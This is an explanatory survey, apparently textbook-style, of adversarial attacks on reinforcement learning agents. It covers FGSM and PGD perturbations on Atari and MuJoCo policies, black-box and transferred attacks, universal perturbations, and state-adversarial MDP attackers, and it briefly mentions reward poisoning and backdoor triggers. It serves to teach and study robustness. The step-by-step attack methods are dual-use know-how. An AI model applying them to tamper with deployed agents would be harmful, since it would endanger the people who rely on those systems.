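# Adversarial Examples Against Reinforcement Learning Agents and Their Effect on Research and Deployment

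## Reinforcement learning agents and adversarial examples

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. It has produced agents that play Atari games and Go better than people do, handle objects with robot arms and steer cars. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a trained model err, often through a change too small for people to notice. Researchers first found such inputs for programs that label images. In 2017 several groups showed that they also work against agents trained to play Atari games, and attacks on agents have since been a research subject of their own.

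### The loop of observation, action and reward

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a number called the reward. In the Atari game Pong, a simple version of table tennis, the agent moves the right-hand paddle and the computer moves the left. The standard research version, the Farama Foundation's *Pong*, supplies a colour picture of 210 by 160 pixels at each step and accepts one of six actions, including moving the paddle either way and doing nothing. The reward is 1 when the ball gets past the opponent, −1 when it gets past the agent, and 0 the rest of the time. The game ends when one side has 21 points, and one run from start to finish is called an episode.

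The state is everything that determines what happens next. In Pong, it consists of the positions of the ball and both paddles, and the ball's speed and direction. The agent receives an observation instead of the state. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) gave their agent only the screen. A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is going, so they used the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. Most attacks on agents alter the observation but not the state, such as by changing the pixels the agent receives without changing the ball's path.

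The agent's policy, written π, is the rule that turns an observation into an action, and in modern agents it is usually a neural network. Training aims at a policy with a high return, the total reward over an episode. Most training methods count later rewards for less, by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The discounted return from step t onwards is

R_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

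With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a point won 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 as much as a point won immediately. Published scores are generally undiscounted, so returns in Pong range from −21 for losing every point to 21 for winning every point.

The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. In Pong, when the ball is about to reach the agent's side near the bottom of the screen, moving down has a far higher Q-value than moving up, because moving up loses the point. When the ball is at the other end of the table, all six actions have similar Q-values, since the agent has time to correct a wrong move. An attacker gains most when the Q-values differ widely.

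### Two ways of choosing actions and two test beds

The deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues estimates a Q-value for each action from the pixels, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. Training adjusts the network until each estimate roughly matches the reward just received plus γ times the best Q-value at the next step. In Pong, the resulting agent averaged 20 points, compared with −3 for an expert human player and −20.4 for random button-pressing.

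A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy directly. The best-known example is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). A PPO network outputs a probability for each action. If the action is a quantity, such as a force, the network instead outputs the mean of a normal distribution, and the agent samples the action from that distribution. Training makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and removes the incentive to change the policy too much in one update.

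Atari games are one of the two usual test beds for attacks. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes learning joystick actions directly from raw pixels as a major achievement, but notes that a network trained for one game could not play another well. Learning from raw pixels also helps an attacker, because every pixel can influence the action and no hand-written step removes irrelevant details before they reach the network.

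The other test bed is a set of simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where the observation is a short list of joint readings. The robot in the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* environment is a single leg with a torso. The agent observes 11 numbers (five positions and angles, six velocities) and sets three joint torques. It earns reward for staying upright and moving forward, with a small penalty for large torques. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, but it ends early if the torso sinks to 0.7 metres or tilts by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), so one badly timed push can lose most of the reward. Other robots are much more complicated, such as the foundation's *Humanoid*, which has 348 readings and 17 torques.

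### Adversarial examples in image classifiers

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues discovered adversarial examples in image classifiers and named them. They took pictures that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. For every network they studied and every picture they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. In one set of illustrations, the network labelled altered pictures of quite different things as "ostrich".

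Two further results in the same paper matter for agents. First, the adversarial changes did far more harm than random noise. On images of handwritten digits, changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero. The network still classified 51% of the digits correctly under random noise of size 1, which left them hardly readable. Second, images made to fool one network could also fool others, including networks trained on different pictures. Across pairs of digit classifiers, images made for one network caused error rates between 2% and 87% in another.

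Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why tiny changes can matter so much. The model multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who can change each input by at most ε raises it where the weight is positive and lowers it where the weight is negative. Every change then pushes the sum in the same direction, and the sum changes by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. The total effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on each input stays fixed. With 28,224 inputs (as many as a DQN receives), weights of size 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the sum shifts by about 2.8. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift it by about 0.017.

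A deep network is more than one weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers keep networks close to linear to make them easier to train, and that this leaves them open to the same attack. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) compares adversarial examples to optical illusions and retells their demonstration, in which a classifier labels a picture of a panda a gibbon with high confidence after a small calculated change to the image.

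### The perturbation budget

An attacker who could replace the whole observation would win trivially, so researchers set a limit, the perturbation budget ε. The attacker adds a change δ to the observation, and the size of δ may not exceed ε. What "size" means depends on the norm, a rule for turning a list of changes into one number. Three norms are common. Suppose an observation has three numbers and the attacker changes them by 0.03, −0.04 and 0:

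| Norm | How to compute it | Size of (0.03, −0.04, 0) | What a limit on it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Take the largest single change | 0.04 | A slight change to every number |
| ℓ2 | Square the changes, add them, take the square root | 0.05 | Larger changes where they have most effect |
| ℓ1 | Add up the changes, ignoring signs | 0.07 | A big change to a few numbers |

The same ε therefore permits different amounts of change under different norms. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 also permits a change of 0.04 to all three numbers, whose ℓ1 size is 0.12. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), one of the first studies of attacks on Atari agents, corrected for this by scaling the budget. For an observation of d numbers, it allowed ε under ℓ∞, ε·√d under ℓ2 and ε·d under ℓ1. With d = 28,224 and ε = 0.001, the ℓ1 budget is about 28, enough to turn 28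 pixel values from black to white. In one of the paper's illustrations, an ℓ1 attack on a Pong agent adds a false ball below the real one.

A small budget is supposed to keep the change unnoticed, and for images under ℓ∞ it does. Digital images commonly store each pixel in 256 steps, so a change of 0.001 of the full range is about a quarter of one step. A false ball is also small under ℓ1, but anyone watching the screen could see it. For sensor readings, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) treats the budget as a bound on measurement error, the largest error that might appear in readings from a faulty or manipulated sensor. The units then matter. In Hopper, a change of 0.05 is five centimetres in the height reading, but in the torso-angle reading it is a quarter of the tilt that ends the episode.

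### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim's network, including its weights. The attacker can therefore compute the gradient, which shows how strongly and in which direction each number in the observation affects the output. The attacker can then change every pixel in the harmful direction instead of guessing.

In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the victim's weights. Huang and colleagues tested two versions. In the first, the attacker can use the same game and knows the training method and the network's design, but not the random starting weights. In the second, the attacker does not know the training method either. In both, the attacker trains a separate agent on the same task and computes the changes for that agent, expecting them to work on the victim too, as such changes did between image classifiers. OpenAI describes another method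 for attacking classifiers, in which the attacker sends inputs to the victim, records its outputs and trains a model on them to imitate it.

White-box tests are harder for a defence to pass, while black-box tests are usually closer to what an outsider could do. Both assume that the attacker can access the agent's observations. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explicitly assumes that the attacker can reach the agent's observation channel or infer what passes through it. This access is easy to get when the agent is playing an Atari game on the attacker's own computer, but getting it for a camera inside a robot may be the hardest part of the attack.

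### What changes when the victim is an agent

An attack on an image classifier succeeds when the output differs from the image's correct label, but an agent's observations have no such label. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) point out in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that nobody tells the agent during training which action is right, so it has to discover which actions earn reward. The attacker therefore needs a substitute for the label. Huang and colleagues used the agent's own top-rated action and altered the observations to make the network less likely to choose it, which makes sense only if the agent already plays well.

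An agent's mistake also affects what it observes next. If an altered picture sends the paddle up while the ball is falling, the next observation shows a paddle in the wrong place even if the attacker has stopped. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) describes perturbations that cascade through an episode and compound over time. Their effect depends heavily on where the agent is. In open terrain, the agent may still recover after an attacker removes nearly all the information from its observation, but on a narrow bridge the same interference makes crossing virtually impossible. An attacker can therefore choose when to interfere, an option that attackers of classifiers never have. In an episode of L steps, there are 2^L possible combinations of steps to attack. Zhang and colleagues modeled such attacks formally as a state-adversarial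 Markov decision process (SA-MDP), in which the attacker changes the observation but not the true state.

Researchers therefore measure damage in lost return, the difference between the natural return (without an attack) and the return under attack. Counting wrong actions would be misleading, because an attack in Pong could change dozens of moves while the ball is far away without affecting the score, or lose the agent a point by changing one move at the paddle. The random player's return of −20.4 is a useful reference point, because an agent reduced to that level has lost all the benefit of its training. Since an average can still hide rare episodes with very low returns, *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a software library for testing attacks and defences, includes measures of the worst episodes alongside the mean return and runs each test at several budgets.

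### Attacks on a trained agent and attacks on its training

The attacks described so far target trained agents, whose weights stay fixed while the attacker changes only their inputs. Poisoning instead corrupts the experience from which an agent learns. The corrupted part can be the reward. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) likens false rewards during training to poisoned data in a classifier's training set. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that makes the agent behave badly only when a trigger appears, such as a small mark in the corner of the screen. *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) lists backdoors separately from attacks on observations.

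Poisoning and test-time attacks require different precautions. Poisoning requires access to the training process, so developers can guard against it by controlling where their data and rewards come from. A test-time attack exploits weaknesses that remain after ordinary training, so it can succeed even if the developers used clean data and gave no outsider access to the training process.

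## How a small change to an observation changes the action

The simplest attack on a trained agent needs one gradient calculation per observation. Goodfellow and colleagues derived it from their linear model to attack image classifiers, and named it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Huang and colleagues later applied it to policies. The method uses the loss J, which measures how badly a network's output fits a given label. Training lowers the loss by changing the network's weights, while the attacker raises it by changing the input.

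### The fast gradient sign method

For an observation x, the attacker takes four steps:

1. Run the policy on x and find the action a* with the highest probability. Treat a* as the correct label.
2. Compute the loss J = −log π(a*|x). It is close to 0 when the agent is almost certain to choose a*, and it grows as that probability falls.
3. Compute the gradient of J with respect to x. This gives one number per pixel, which shows how fast the loss would rise if the pixel became brighter.
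4. Raise every pixel with a positive gradient by ε, lower every pixel with a negative gradient by ε, and pass the result to the agent.

As a formula, with θ for the network's weights:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, a*))

An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker move every pixel by ε, so the attack uses only the sign of each gradient, and even a pixel with little influence moves the full distance. Huang and colleagues also derived the changes for ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets. Under ℓ2, the change is proportional to the gradient, so influential pixels move further. Under ℓ1, the attacker starts with the most influential pixels and pushes each to its limit until the budget runs out.

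A DQN needs some preparation first. It always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so its output, read as probabilities, is 1 for that action and 0 for all others. A tiny change to a pixel nearly always leaves this output exactly as it was. The gradient is therefore zero for almost every observation, and the attacker has nothing to follow. Huang and colleagues solved this by passing the Q-values through a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into probabilities:

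p(a) = e^{Q(a)} / Σ_b e^{Q(b)}

The softmax converts Q-values of 2 and 1, for example, into probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, which change smoothly with the pixels. With two actions, the loss is J = log(1 + e^{−g}), where g is the gap between the two Q-values, so raising the loss means narrowing the gap and eventually reversing it. The attacker uses the softmax only to compute the loss, and the agent still chooses the action with the highest Q-value.

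### An illustration with 28,224 inputs

The linear model can show how such a step reverses a choice. Suppose that a DQN in Pong rates moving down 1.0 higher than moving up, and that this gap is a weighted sum of its 28,224 inputs, with every weight of size 0.05. (The numbers are invented.) The attacker may change each input by ε = 0.001. If every change has the harmful sign, the gap shrinks by

28,224 × 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 1.41

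and falls from 1.0 to −0.41, so the agent moves up and misses the ball. With random signs, the typical shift is only

√28,224 × 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 0.008

which is far too small to matter. The chosen signs do 168 times as much as random ones, and 168 is the square root of the number of inputs. For an agent with eight sensor readings the ratio would be only 2.8. Equal weights are the best case for the attacker. If a few pixels carry most of the influence, the advantage over random noise is smaller.

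### Projected gradient descent

FGSM takes the gradient once and then moves the full distance ε in a straight line. If the gradient turns along the way, some pixels end up on the wrong side. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x_{k+1} = clip_ε( x_k + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x_k, a*)) )

Clipping moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to the edge of the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested PGD on image classifiers, starting from 100,000 random points within the budget around each of several images. The loss levelled off after a few steps and reached nearly the same value from every start, although the resulting perturbations were far apart. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find a perturbation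 with much higher loss than PGD finds. PGD has become a standard test because of this conjecture, but the conjecture concerns only the loss on a single input.

Raising an agent's loss at one step does not necessarily lower its return for the episode. Mohan and colleagues attacked a DQN that lands a simulated spacecraft, using perturbation budgets (ε) up to 0.05. Averaged over the budgets, the agent kept about 79% of its natural return under FGSM and 85% under PGD, so FGSM did more harm even though it is the weaker search. Part of the reason may be that their PGD takes ten steps of ε/10 by default. With that setting, a reading moves the full ε only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step.

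### The first tests on Atari agents

Huang and colleagues tested FGSM on four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained agents with DQN and two policy-gradient methods, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). TRPO is a forerunner of PPO, and A3C runs many copies of the agent in parallel. All agents had the same network design, so differences between them come from the training method or from chance.

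For each game and method, the researchers trained five policies from different random starting weights. They kept up to three that scored within 80% of the best over the last ten rounds of training. Some combinations, such as A3C on Seaquest, left only one. Each reported return is an average over ten episodes. This selection ensures that the attacked policies could play well, but it also means that each comparison between training methods uses one to three policies per method.

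Every combination of game and method was vulnerable. In many cases, an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.001 cut the agent's return by at least half. A change this small disappears when software stores the picture in whole brightness steps, so an attacker could not deliver it through the screen or an image file. The attacker would have to add it after the software has converted the picture to decimal numbers.

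At the same ε, the ℓ1 attack did the most damage. The false ball in Pong was an ℓ1 attack. The DQN chose a good move without the false ball, but with it missed the real ball and lost the point. A human player might make the same mistake, since the picture contains two balls. The ℓ∞ result is harder to explain, because nothing in that attack would mislead a person.

DQN agents lost more performance than the other agents, especially under ℓ∞ attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Huang and colleagues do not explain why. One possible cause is that a DQN agent switches actions as soon as another action has the highest Q-value, whereas an agent that samples its actions only becomes somewhat more likely to choose a wrong one. Their experiment does not separate this effect from other differences between the methods.

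### Perturbations that work on other agents

It was not obvious that an attack computed on one agent would harm another. Image classifiers often learn from the same fixed set of pictures, but each agent gathers its own experience, and even its random starting weights affect which situations it encounters. Two agents trained on the same game could therefore have learned to respond to quite different features.

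Huang and colleagues tested every pairing of their selected agents. Perturbations worked best on the agent they were computed for, less well on another agent trained by the same method, and least well on an agent trained by a different method. Even in the last case, they lowered the return significantly in most games, particularly at larger ε. In most cases, ℓ1 attacks lost almost none of their effect when transferred between agents trained by different methods. That makes sense if those attacks draw things such as false balls, which any competent player must react to.

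An attacker who can send observations to the victim and read its outputs does not need a substitute agent. Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated the gradient by slightly raising and lowering one input at a time and recording how the output changed. This takes two queries per input, or 56,448 for a single DQN observation, which is too slow for an attack during play. They reduced the number of queries by sampling some pixels at random and then searching around the most influential ones, since large gradients tend to cluster in one part of an image. They also computed a perturbation from a few frames and reused it on later ones, which made the attack fast enough to run in real time.

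### Near-linearity in many dimensions

FGSM's success is evidence for the linear explanation, because a single straight step would rarely work if the network's output curved sharply within the allowed perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image progressively further along the FGSM direction and found that a classifier's scores for each label changed almost linearly over long stretches. They also attacked a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, so a model doesn't need to be deep to have this weakness.

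The same idea could explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear model, changing an input in a direction that harms one should harm the rest. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by making adversarial examples for a deep network and giving them to two simpler models, one linear and one strongly non-linear. When the linear model and the deep network both erred, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the non-linear model and the deep network, the rate was 54.3%. The researchers acknowledged that linearity does not explain all the shared mistakes.

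Other results fit the linear explanation less well. Mądry and colleagues found harmful perturbations that pointed against the gradient, and larger perturbations resembled the gradient direction less. Neither would happen in a linear network. Linearity therefore explains why an attack that needs little computation succeeds, but it does not describe all the perturbations that a longer search can find.

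The number of inputs should matter too, if many small effects have to add up. Mohan and colleagues tested agents that observe only 8 numbers in the landing task and 25 in a simulated highway. The attacks mostly reduced returns only mildly, even though the largest budget was fifty times the 0.001 that halved returns on Atari. On the highway, the DQN kept 97% of its return under FGSM. But an agent trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a method for continuous actions, kept only 59% in the landing task under PGD, so an agent with eight inputs can also be fragile.

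The comparison with Atari is loose because the tasks, budgets and units differ. Two of the agents are also poor evidence of robustness. The PPO agent for the landing task had learned little, and some attacks raised its return. The highway PPO agent's score stayed at 1.000 times its natural value under every attack and defence, which would also happen if the agent hardly reacted to its observations. A better test would vary only the number of inputs within one task.

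### Narrow gaps between actions

A perturbation changes an agent's action when it makes another action score higher than the one the agent would have taken, so an agent should be easier to attack when those scores are close. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2021) proved a result of this kind for a linear policy. Such a policy scores each action a by multiplying the observation by a list of weights w_a, and takes the action with the highest score.

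The proof assumes that, in a set of states that supply much of the reward, the best action's score exceeds every other score by at least c and at most d. It also assumes that one action, b, forfeits the reward in many of those states, and that the weight lists of different actions do not overlap much. The attacker adds k·w_b to every observation, where w_b is the weight list of b. This raises the score of b by k‖w_b‖² and every other score by at most a fraction α of that. Once k(1 − α)‖w_b‖² exceeds d, the agent takes b in all of those states, so the attacker needs a smaller change when d is smaller. A random change of the same length barely moves any score, too little to overcome a lead of at least c, so the agent still takes the best action.

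When the gap between two actions' Q-values is narrow, choosing the worse action lowers the expected return only slightly. These small losses can add up, because the expected loss of undiscounted return equals the expected sum of the gaps between the best action and the chosen one over the attacked episode, if the Q-values are exact. An agent under attack at every step could therefore lose Pong through hundreds of slightly wrong moves or through 21 badly wrong ones. The returns that Huang and colleagues report are consistent with either, and Korkmaz's experiments do not vary the gaps. The proposition shows that narrow gaps suffice in a simple model, but how much they contribute in trained networks remains an open question.

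### Features that predict reward but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave a different explanation, based on the data, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that pictures contain patterns that people do not notice but that predict the label. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if the correlation holds under the worst perturbation within the budget. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, so an attacker can reverse the ones that are useful but not robust.

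The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers altered each training picture slightly until a network assigned it to a different class, then labelled the picture with that wrong class. To a person, the new training set looks entirely mislabelled, with pictures of dogs labelled "cat", for example. They trained a fresh network on this set and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. It got 63.3% right when they had picked the wrong classes at random, and 43.7% when each class always received the same wrong label, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training and 10% for guessing. The only useful information in the new training set was in the small perturbations, so these must have contained real evidence about the classes.

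This also explains transfer, since networks trained on similar data will pick up similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered pictures and found that transferred attacks most often fooled the designs that learned most from these pictures. They acknowledge that adversarial examples may also have other causes. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) adds that brittle features may be entangled with robust ones and so less strange than they look.

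For an agent, the equivalent would be a faint pattern on the screen that predicts which action earns reward. Korkmaz looked for signs of such patterns in agents trained with double DQN, a refinement of DQN. If the policy uses a pattern to choose a certain action, adding the pattern should push it towards that action in many different situations. The strength of this effect varied by game. In CrazyClimber, 71% of the actions that changed became the same action, compared with only 19% in TimePilot.

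In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, Korkmaz (2021) set one pixel at a time to zero and recorded how much Q-value the agent would lose by acting on the altered image. In BankHeist, a sensitive region coincided with the fuel gauge, which matters because the player loses a life when the fuel runs out. In RoadRunner, the sensitive pixels were in a part of the screen that the agent cannot visit. A policy that depends on such pixels is probably using a pattern that happened to accompany reward during training.

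This evidence is weaker than that from the relabelling experiment. The linear proposition also predicts a shift towards one action, since adding k·w_b makes the agent choose b everywhere, whether or not w_b corresponds to a real pattern in the game.

### Harmful directions shared across states and games

Korkmaz's most surprising result is how widely a single perturbation works. Korkmaz took one random observation from one episode, found the smallest change that altered the agent's action, and added that change, scaled to a fixed length, to every observation in a different episode. In another test, the original observation came from a different game.

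Korkmaz measured the impact on a scale where 0 is the agent's return without perturbations and 1 is its return from taking the worst possible action at every step. The perturbations were small enough that random noise of the same length had little effect. They were found with two search methods, the Carlini–Wagner method, which minimizes the ℓ2 size of the change, and an elastic-net method, which also penalizes the ℓ1 size and so alters fewer pixels. The table gives averages over ten episodes.

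| Game | New perturbation for each observation (elastic-net) | One perturbation from the same game (elastic-net) | One perturbation from another game (elastic-net) | One perturbation from another game (Carlini–Wagner) | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| RoadRunner | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| JamesBond | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
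| CrazyClimber | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| TimePilot | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Pong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.05 |

In most of the games, one fixed perturbation did at least as much harm as a new one for every observation. In JamesBond, for example, this was because the fixed perturbation kept pushing the agent towards the same wrong action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles, while new perturbations pushed it towards a different wrong action each time. Fixed perturbations also take much less computation during an attack, because the attacker can compute one in advance and needs no gradient during play.

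The evidence for sharing is strong within a game, but across games it depends on the method used to find the perturbation. Elastic-net perturbations from another game did substantial harm in all six games. Carlini–Wagner perturbations did so in RoadRunner and Pong and to some extent in JamesBond, but in the other three games they did no more harm than random noise.

Korkmaz found that perturbations computed for ordinary double-DQN agents still harmed adversarially trained versions of the same method. The evidence for transfer between different algorithms, DQN and policy-gradient methods, comes instead from earlier work by Huang and colleagues.

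Korkmaz concludes that the games contain related brittle features, so the training environments are partly at fault. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) interprets the same finding as a sign of an approximately linear structure in what policies learn. Both interpretations fit the data. But Pong and CrazyClimber look nothing alike, and it is hard to see what faint pattern would predict reward in both, so a property shared by the networks seems at least as likely an explanation. All the agents were DQN variants that process Atari screens, and a direction that disrupts one such network may disrupt the others whatever the game.

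### Work from 2025 and 2026

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose superposition as the cause, while noting that no explanation is yet widely accepted. A network in superposition represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap slightly. In normal use only a few features are active at once, so the overlaps do little harm. An attacker can activate many features by small amounts δ₁, δ₂, … so that their effects on a target feature all add up. If oᵢ is the overlap of feature i with the target, the target shifts by Σ δᵢoᵢ. Small effects accumulate as in the linear model, but here they accumulate between features within the network and can build up from layer to layer.

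Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy networks that represent 100 features with 20 neurons. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, and they had to measure superposition indirectly. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) also used synthetic data in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, where they could calculate the most harmful perturbation from the overlaps between features. PGD found nearly the same perturbation. Networks trained on similar data developed similar overlaps, which may be another reason attacks transfer between networks.

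Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found that image classifiers have at least two kinds of weakness. For each attacked network, they trained four more copies from different random starts. If an adversarial example also changed the copies' outputs, it exploited features that all the networks had learned. If the copies barely reacted, it exploited a quirk of the attacked network, which they call a bug. On CIFAR-10, about 64% of successful attacks exploited bugs by their loosest threshold when each pixel value could change by at most 1/255, or one brightness step. When the limit was 8/255, only 0.2% did.

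If policies behave the same way, this would help to explain the transfer results on Atari. The budget of 0.001 that halved many returns is well below one brightness step, and quirks of a single network should be common at that size. Transfer between training methods worked better at larger budgets. However, neither Crawford and colleagues' work nor the two papers on superposition covered agents. Their results make it likely that fragility has several causes and that how much each contributes depends on the budget, but nobody has yet measured those contributions in a trained policy.

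Agents that plan with a world model, a learned simulation of their environment, have more components that could fail. *ARB4WM* (2026) points out that most earlier attack research does not show which component fails.

These accounts all concern a single decision, but the environment can enlarge the error over an episode. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured how quickly two almost identical starting states drift apart under the same trained policy in tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling simulated robots. In some cases the motion was chaotic, and one small change to the state eventually led to very different movements and rewards, even for policies that performed well on average. FGSM and PGD do not exploit this because, as *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) observes, such gradient attacks consider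 only the current step.

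## How an attacker plans over a whole episode

An attacker who looks beyond the current step may let the agent do well now so that it loses more reward later. Defining the most damaging attack requires a model of the whole episode that includes the attacker, usually the SA-MDP of Zhang and colleagues.

### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical description of an agent's task. It consists of states, actions, a reward R(s, a, s′), a discount factor γ, and the probability p(s′|s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

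An SA-MDP adds an attacker ν and, for every state s, a set B(s) of observations that the attacker may show the agent. B(s) usually contains everything within the perturbation budget ε of s. Each step then runs as follows:

1. The environment is in state s.
2. The attacker picks an observation ν(s) from B(s).
3. The agent receives only ν(s) and takes action a with probability π(a|ν(s)).
4. The environment pays the reward and moves on from the true state s.

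All the damage therefore comes from the agent's own wrong actions. In earlier theory on "robust" MDPs, by contrast, the environment itself may vary (a robot may be heavier than expected, for example), but the agent still observes the true state.

Suppose the agent's policy is fixed. Let Ṽ(s) be the return the agent can expect from state s under the strongest possible attack. Zhang and colleagues proved that Ṽ satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of each state in terms of the states that may follow it:

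Ṽ(s) = min_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} Σ_a π(a|ŝ) Σ_{s′} p(s′|s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ·Ṽ(s′)]

The bracket holds the reward for one step plus the discounted value of the next state, where the attack continues. The two sums average this quantity over the actions the agent might take after observing ŝ and the states those actions might lead to. The attacker picks the ŝ that minimizes this average. Since Ṽ appears on both sides of the equation, the attacker accounts for all later attacks when choosing ŝ at each step.

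If there are few states, a computer can solve the equation by repetition. It starts by guessing 0 for every state, computes the right-hand side, uses the results as the next guess, and continues until the values barely change. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, about 460 rounds reduce it to 1% of its original size or less.

### A three-state example

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the model with an example that has three states, S1, S2 and S3, and two actions. The agent can stay in its current state or move to the next one (S1 to S2, S2 to S3, or S3 to S1). It receives a reward of 1 when it moves out of S1 or stays in S2 or S3, and no reward otherwise.

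Without an attacker, the best policy is to leave S1 and stay in the other two states. It earns 1 at every step, which with γ = 0.99 adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

Now suppose the attacker may show the agent any of the three states. When the agent is in S1, the attacker shows S2, so the agent stays and earns nothing. When the agent is in S2 or S3, the attacker shows S1, so the agent moves and earns nothing. The return is 0 from every starting state.

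A policy that chooses between the two actions at random earns 0.5 per step on average, for a return of 50. The attack does not lower this return, because the agent's choices don't depend on what it observes. The policy that is optimal without an attacker becomes the worst one under attack. Zhang and colleagues also use this example to prove that an SA-MDP may have no policy that is best in every state, which complicates training.

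This example involves no neural network, so the weakness cannot come from linearity, superposition or brittle features. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* gives a second such example with a much weaker attacker. An agent uses an exact table of values to cross a grid, reach a target and avoid traps. The attacker can shift the agent's observed position by only one cell. Without the attack, the agent easily reaches the target and earns 1. Under the attack, it repeatedly walks into a trap, losing 1 each time, so its total loss grows without limit. A more robust network would not help because the agent already reads its observations perfectly.

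### Why finding the attack is a reinforcement learning problem

To the attacker, a fixed agent is just another part of the environment. Zhang and colleagues proved that the attacker's task is itself an ordinary MDP:

| | The agent's task | The attacker's task |
|---|---|---|
| What the player observes | The altered observation ŝ | The true state s |
| What the player chooses | An action a | An observation ŝ from B(s) |
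| Reward | r | −r |
| Probability of reaching s′ | p(s′∣s, a) | Σ_a π(a∣ŝ) · p(s′∣s, a) |

The general theory of MDPs implies that, under mild conditions, a strongest attack exists and needs neither randomness nor memory. It also implies that an attacker can search for this attack with any reinforcement learning algorithm, including the one that trained the agent.

The proof assumes that the agent has no memory either. If the agent has memory, the attacker's state has to include what the agent remembers. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) tested agents that track which true states are still consistent with their past observations and actions. Some of the attackers in these tests could observe that record as well as the true state.

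### Why the worst action now may not be the worst attack

A natural shortcut is to force the action with the lowest Q-value at every step. A small example shows what this misses. (The numbers are invented, there is no discounting, and the attacker can induce any action.) In state A, the agent has three actions:

- Action 1 pays 10 and ends the episode.
- Action 2 pays 0 and ends the episode.
- Action 3 pays 2 and leads to state B, where the agent normally earns 5 but an attacker can push it to −20.

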